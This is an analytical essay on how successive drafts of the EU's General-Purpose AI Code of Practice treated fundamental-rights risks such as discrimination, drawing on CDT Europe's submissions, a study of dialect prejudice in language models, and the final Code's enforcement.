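| Tests and their results | AI Office | AI Office and downstream providers |
| Steps taken to fix problems with data, and how well they worked | No requirement | AI Office and downstream providers |
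| Reasons for choosing particular tests, and the tests' known limits | No requirement | AI Office and downstream providers |

Under the draft, a software firm that builds a CV-screening tool would know roughly what data its language model was trained on, but it would have no right to know whether the model's developer had tested it for bias or what the tests had found.

The chairs had largely followed the Act, which lists the information for the AI Office in one annex and a shorter set for downstream providers in another. But the shorter list is only a minimum. Article 53 also requires the documentation to give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and to enable them to meet their duties under the Act. It is hard to see how the software firm could understand a model's limitations without the test results, so CDT Europe's request seems well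 founded in law.

CDT Europe cited *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (2024), by Winecoff and Bogen, on the importance of design choices. The citation directly links the European submission to CDT's AI Governance Lab. The report is presented as the lab's research, Bogen directs the lab, and Amy Winecoff was a fellow there, according to the Siegel Family Endowment's *Q&A with Siegel Research Fellow at Center for Democracy & Technology*.

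Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed methods for documenting AI and 21 papers with evidence on how documentation works in practice. They explain that documentation matters especially for general-purpose models because a company that buys access to another company's model usually cannot ask the people who built it, as an in-house team could. The buyer therefore depends on what the developer has written down. It also needs to know how the developer tested the model, because a good result on one task may mean little for another.

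Winecoff and Bogen acknowledge that the evidence that documentation improves decisions is limited. Only eight of the 37 proposals came with empirical evidence. In one study of 23 practitioners, those who received documentation about a dataset were more likely to notice ethical problems without prompting, but both groups struggled to work out what to do about them. Documentation is also often poor. Fewer than 30 per cent of public model cards, the short summaries that developers publish with their models, contain evaluation results, and some developers copy text from the documentation of other systems.

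Too much detail can overwhelm readers, according to the same report, and CDT Europe was asking for a lot. To make the extra material usable, it also asked developers to explain how to interpret test results for particular applications. The software firm would still have to test its own tool. Winecoff and Bogen warn that safeguards in a general-purpose model may fail once another company adapts the model, so the developer's results cannot show that the finished product is safe.

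Another objection is commercial secrecy, which the Act protects in the form of trade secrets. Brundage and Ball noted that details of what a developer trains a model to optimise could be commercially sensitive, but they also wanted developers to tell the public what goals and values they had given their models. Hugging Face likewise asked for downstream providers to receive more of the information reserved for the AI Office. CDT Europe had support on disclosure from people who disagreed with it about which risks should come first.

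### Open-source models

The Act requires documentation to include any "applicable" acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may do with a model. The chairs also listed the minimum contents of a valid policy, including how the provider monitors use and when it suspends users. CDT Europe objected that this would in effect require every provider to have such a policy. Most open-source licences do not restrict how people use the software, partly so that developers can combine components without conflicting conditions. CDT Europe asked the chairs to clarify that an open-source provider must disclose a policy if it has one, but need not adopt one.

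This is a sensible reading of "applicable", though it would affect few providers, given the Act's exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. Which licences qualify for the exemption matters more, and CDT Europe asked the Code's drafters to help settle this. Some developers release models under "responsible AI" licences, which prohibit certain harmful uses. If these licences qualify, more developers may adopt them, and could then ask hosting platforms to remove versions that break the licence terms. But the restrictions would make it harder to combine models under different licences.

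A similar dispute concerns training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, says an open AI system must come with enough information about its data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. CDT Europe worried that such a rule could discourage developers from using proprietary data in open models, leaving those models less able to compete with closed ones. It wanted the chairs to consult on both questions, or at least set out the possible interpretations, but did not take a side on either.

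CDT Europe also asked what security the Code would require for a model that its developers intend to publish. The draft required protection for "unreleased" model parameters, but every open model is unreleased at first, and some groups develop theirs in public from the start. Strict secrecy would greatly burden such groups and might achieve little. It would be more useful before a developer has finished testing a model for dangerous capabilities, since nobody can recall the parameters once they are public.

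## From the third draft to the final Code

The chairs published a second draft of the Code in December 2024. It kept discrimination among the risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk had to assess, and listed other rights risks as "additional". It also encouraged providers to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions where necessary. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to the additional risks and made assessing those risks optional. Providers had to publish the documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

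The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was closer to a finished document in other ways. It had two commitments for all providers of general-purpose models and 16 more for those whose models pose systemic risk, and it no longer contained performance indicators.

### What became optional

Four risks remained compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) called the optional list "shockingly broad" in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. The list included risks to free expression, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and democratic processes, as well as major accidents, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery.

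Providers had to consider an optional risk if it was reasonably foreseeable, but were to select it for further assessment only if it was specific to their models' high-impact capabilities. They had to define tiers of increasing danger for each compulsory risk and decide which tier would be unacceptable, but did not have to do this for an optional risk, even one they had selected. Independent assessors would examine only the risks the provider had identified, so a provider that left out discrimination would not need anyone outside to assess that risk.

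The drafters gave several reasons for the change. They tied systemic risk closely to high-impact capabilities, whereas bias also occurs in much weaker models. They also thought the rights risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, they explained that developers cannot know every use of a general-purpose model, so downstream providers should be responsible. They also wanted to make compliance easy by building on the safety frameworks many companies already had.

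### The definition of systemic risk

On 18 March 2025, CDT Europe replied that the drafters had read the Act too narrowly and created a two-stage test. A model first had to qualify as posing systemic risk, usually because of the computing power used in training. Each risk then had to come from the capabilities that distinguish the most advanced models. CDT Europe considered the second stage unnecessary because Recital 111 of the Act already describes the thresholds as "strong predictors" of systemic risk.

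But the second stage has a basis in the Act. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The same sentence later lists harm to fundamental rights as one of the effects that can make such a risk significant. CDT Europe cited the part about fundamental rights but criticised the draft for the words "specific to", without acknowledging that those words come from the Act.

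Recital 110 helps CDT Europe's case more. It lists harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, among the risks identified in international approaches. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues add that the recital comes almost entirely from the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 countries agreed for developers of advanced AI. Laura Caroli, one of those colleagues, had helped write the Act as a European Parliament staffer.

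A recital cannot override an article, but it can help to interpret an ambiguous one, and "specific to" is ambiguous. It more plausibly means that advanced capabilities must make a risk substantially worse, because this reading gives the recital's examples some purpose. Discrimination might then qualify. If a risk had to exist only in the most advanced models, even cyber offence would not qualify, since weaker models can help attackers too.

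CDT Europe also returned to its 2024 argument that scale itself creates risk. Recital 110 supports this argument, stating that systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek said was below the compute threshold. If the Commission designated such a model because it had many users, it would be strange for the provider to ignore the harms that come from wide use.

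Another good argument is that the Act requires providers of these models to report serious incidents, which it defines to include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A developer would therefore have to report a breach after it happened, but under the third draft it could choose not to look for the risk beforehand.

### Prejudice against a dialect

CDT Europe also argued that some rights risks do come from high-impact capabilities. As evidence, it cited a study of dialect prejudice by Hofmann and colleagues, which it had also cited in 2024. They paired about 2,000 tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English that had the same meaning, then asked language models about the person who wrote each text. The prompts did not mention race. The models included GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

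The models associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. Hofmann and colleagues also set up imaginary criminal trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. In murder trials where the models had to choose between life imprisonment and death, they sentenced 27.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English to death, compared with 22.8 per cent of those who used standard English.

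Larger models processed the dialect better, but their outputs were more prejudiced against its speakers. Open prejudice, which appears when a prompt names a racial group, decreased with model size, so a developer that tested only for open prejudice could think the problem was going away.

The study is useful evidence for CDT Europe, but it does not settle the dispute. The prejudice grew with scale, as one would expect of a risk linked to capabilities, but small models from 2019 also showed it. It is therefore specific to advanced capabilities only on the looser reading of the definition. The study also covers only one American dialect and models that are now several generations old, so a provider would need to repeat the tests on its own model and in European languages.

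### Whether other laws fill the gap

CDT Europe found gaps in all four sources of protection the drafters had named: the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

Most of the AI Act's duties on fundamental rights apply only to high-risk systems. A company can build a powerful model into a product outside that category, such as a writing assistant, without taking on those duties. Even among deployers of high-risk systems, few must carry out an Article 27 assessment. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias, but CDT Europe argued that it applies to a model's developer only if the developer also provides the high-risk system. This leaves a gap for the model's original training data, although the system's provider must still check any data it uses for its own training or testing.

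The GDPR is the drafters' best example, at least for privacy. CDT Europe objected that regulators were still working out how it applies to AI models. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board had said that whether a model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, must be decided case by case. CDT Europe wanted the Code to standardise the safeguards and make developers minimise their use of personal data. But the GDPR already requires data minimisation wherever it applies. The Code could have made this duty clearer and easier to enforce, though that is a smaller benefit than filling a gap in the law.

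The other two laws cover much less. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, so a model developer that runs neither has no such duty. The Digital Markets Act regulates the largest digital companies, known as gatekeepers, and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. It is hard to see why the drafters included it.

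They also had little basis for relying on downstream providers. Like the first draft, the third did not require developers to tell these companies how they had checked their training data for bias. CDT Europe noted that the draft included a general commitment to give downstream providers whatever information they needed to understand a model, but it doubted that developers would do so unless the Code required specific information.

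### The letter and the article

Later in March, sixteen organisations and individuals, including CDT Europe, ARTICLE 19 and the Ada Lovelace Institute, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for digital policy. In the letter, which CDT published as *Civil society's urgent warning*, they asked her to put fundamental rights, CSAM and NCII back among the risks that providers must assess.

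The letter's main new argument was that only one of the companies' own safety frameworks cited by the drafters seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination. If the signatories were right, building on these frameworks would make compliance easier partly by leaving out the risks in dispute.

They also cited a letter of 25 March in which the Act's lead negotiators said that systemic risks did not need such a narrow definition. The letter is good evidence of what some lawmakers intended, but the negotiators wrote it after the Act was in force, and it cannot change the text. The passage the signatories quoted from the Act describes the effects of a systemic risk but omits the link to high-impact capabilities.

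In an article published on 28 March, Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues explained why developers have to do some work themselves. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a large collection of images used to train AI, only because outsiders could access the dataset. Most training data is closed, so the developer is often the only one who can search it and remove such material, however well a downstream company tests its product.

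The article was more speculative about motives. At a civil-society workshop that week, a participant had described the need to reduce requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the process was "buckling under pressure from corporate interests". One anonymous remark is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since the drafters also had a serious legal argument.

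### The final Code

The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025), moved partway towards CDT Europe's position. It replaced the optional list with a procedure that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must follow. The provider must first list the risks its model could pose, drawing on five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples include discrimination, privacy, CSAM and NCII.

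The provider then considers the nature and sources of each risk and decides which risks are systemic. It must consider information about similar models, serious incidents and near misses, as well as relevant material from the AI Office. It must always treat the four compulsory risks from the third draft as systemic.

CDT Europe won less on the definition. An appendix still requires a systemic risk to be linked to high-impact capabilities, so a provider can consider discrimination and conclude that it is not systemic. The chairs had not changed their minds either, and in a statement published with the final chapter they urged the Commission to apply these duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the statement.

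If a provider does identify a rights risk as systemic, however, its obligations are much stricter than under the third draft. The provider must estimate the risk's probability and severity, and set either risk tiers or other criteria for what is acceptable. It may not go ahead with the model unless it judges the risk acceptable. Independent evaluators must normally take part in testing, though the Code allows exceptions, for instance when the provider cannot find anyone qualified.

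The provider must also report to the AI Office how it searched for risks of all five types. This may be the most valuable change for CDT Europe, because the Office can now check whether a company had good reasons for leaving out discrimination. Under the third draft, the outside assessors had no duty to look for omissions.

The public will see much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, a group of MEPs complained that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on risk assessment. But one of them, Brando Benifei, said lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights.

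Downstream providers did not gain much either. Under the final Code, they receive basic information about a model and its training data, and can ask for more if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. But the developer's account of how it dealt with bias in the training data is still intended for the authorities. CDT Europe had asked since the first draft for downstream providers to receive this account too. It published its reaction to the final Code on 11 July, according to ETCentric's *EU Releases AI Practices Code to Help with Legal Compliance*.

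Other groups were also only partly satisfied. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* credited the Code with progress but criticized the drafters for putting private-sector interests ahead of stronger rights protections. CCIA Europe (2025), a trade association for technology companies, objected that the final Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". This objection is hard to reconcile with the rights provisions, at least, since a provider may still conclude that none of these risks is systemic.

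### One biased model under three texts

Suppose a company develops a large language model that rates speakers of a certain dialect, most of whom belong to an ethnic minority, as less employable. A software firm uses the model in a tool that ranks job applicants by their covering letters.

The first draft would have required the developer to assess and reduce large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. Marking down a minority's dialect could well count as indirect discrimination, which EU law prohibits, so the developer would have been unwise to ignore the bias, even if it could argue that dialect is not a protected characteristic.

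Under the third draft, the provider could have noted that much smaller models have the same bias and concluded that the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities. It would not then have needed to set a limit on the bias or have outsiders test for it. It would have recorded any measures against bias in its training data, but the software firm would have had no specific right to see that record.

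Under the final Code, the developer must consider discrimination when it lists possible risks. A competent search of the literature would turn up Hofmann and colleagues' finding that prejudice can grow as models get larger, which makes the bias harder to dismiss. If the developer decides that the risk is systemic, it must test for the risk, set criteria for an acceptable level and hold back the model if those criteria are not met. If it decides that the risk is not systemic, it must still describe its search to the AI Office.

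The developer also has duties after release. If the tool rejects applicants in breach of equality law and the developer learns that its model contributed, the developer must normally report this to the AI Office within 15 days. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the deadline is five days.

### Signatories and enforcement

According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, most leading Western AI companies signed the Code, with Meta the main exception. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter in 2025, but that chapter contains the rules on rights risks.

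Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on model providers, whether or not they signed the Code. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order a provider to reduce a risk. Fines have the same ceiling as those for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. According to the European Commission, the AI Office had already spent the previous year receiving information from providers and discussing compliance with them.

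It is uncertain how much of this effort will go to fundamental rights. Bertuzzi suggests that limited resources and the recent hacking incidents involving AI agents might lead the AI Office to concentrate on catastrophic risks. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe told him that the Commission should resist this and ask whether providers have "adequately considered" risks to fundamental rights and society. She has a good case for at least checking how providers reached their decisions, which would take far less work than testing every model for bias.

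The *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026 offers some evidence of how one signatory treats rights risks. The framework, which also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the Code, covers the four compulsory risks and has no category for discrimination or privacy. It defines systemic risk as a risk of severe harm, with examples that involve more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A hiring bias that harms many people a little at a time would not resemble either example.

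OpenAI may not have broken the Code. It may have considered discrimination and decided that it was not systemic, and its reports to the AI Office may explain why. OpenAI's framework is also incomplete on harmful manipulation, one of the compulsory risks. The Code requires measurable tiers for this risk, but OpenAI lists none. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.
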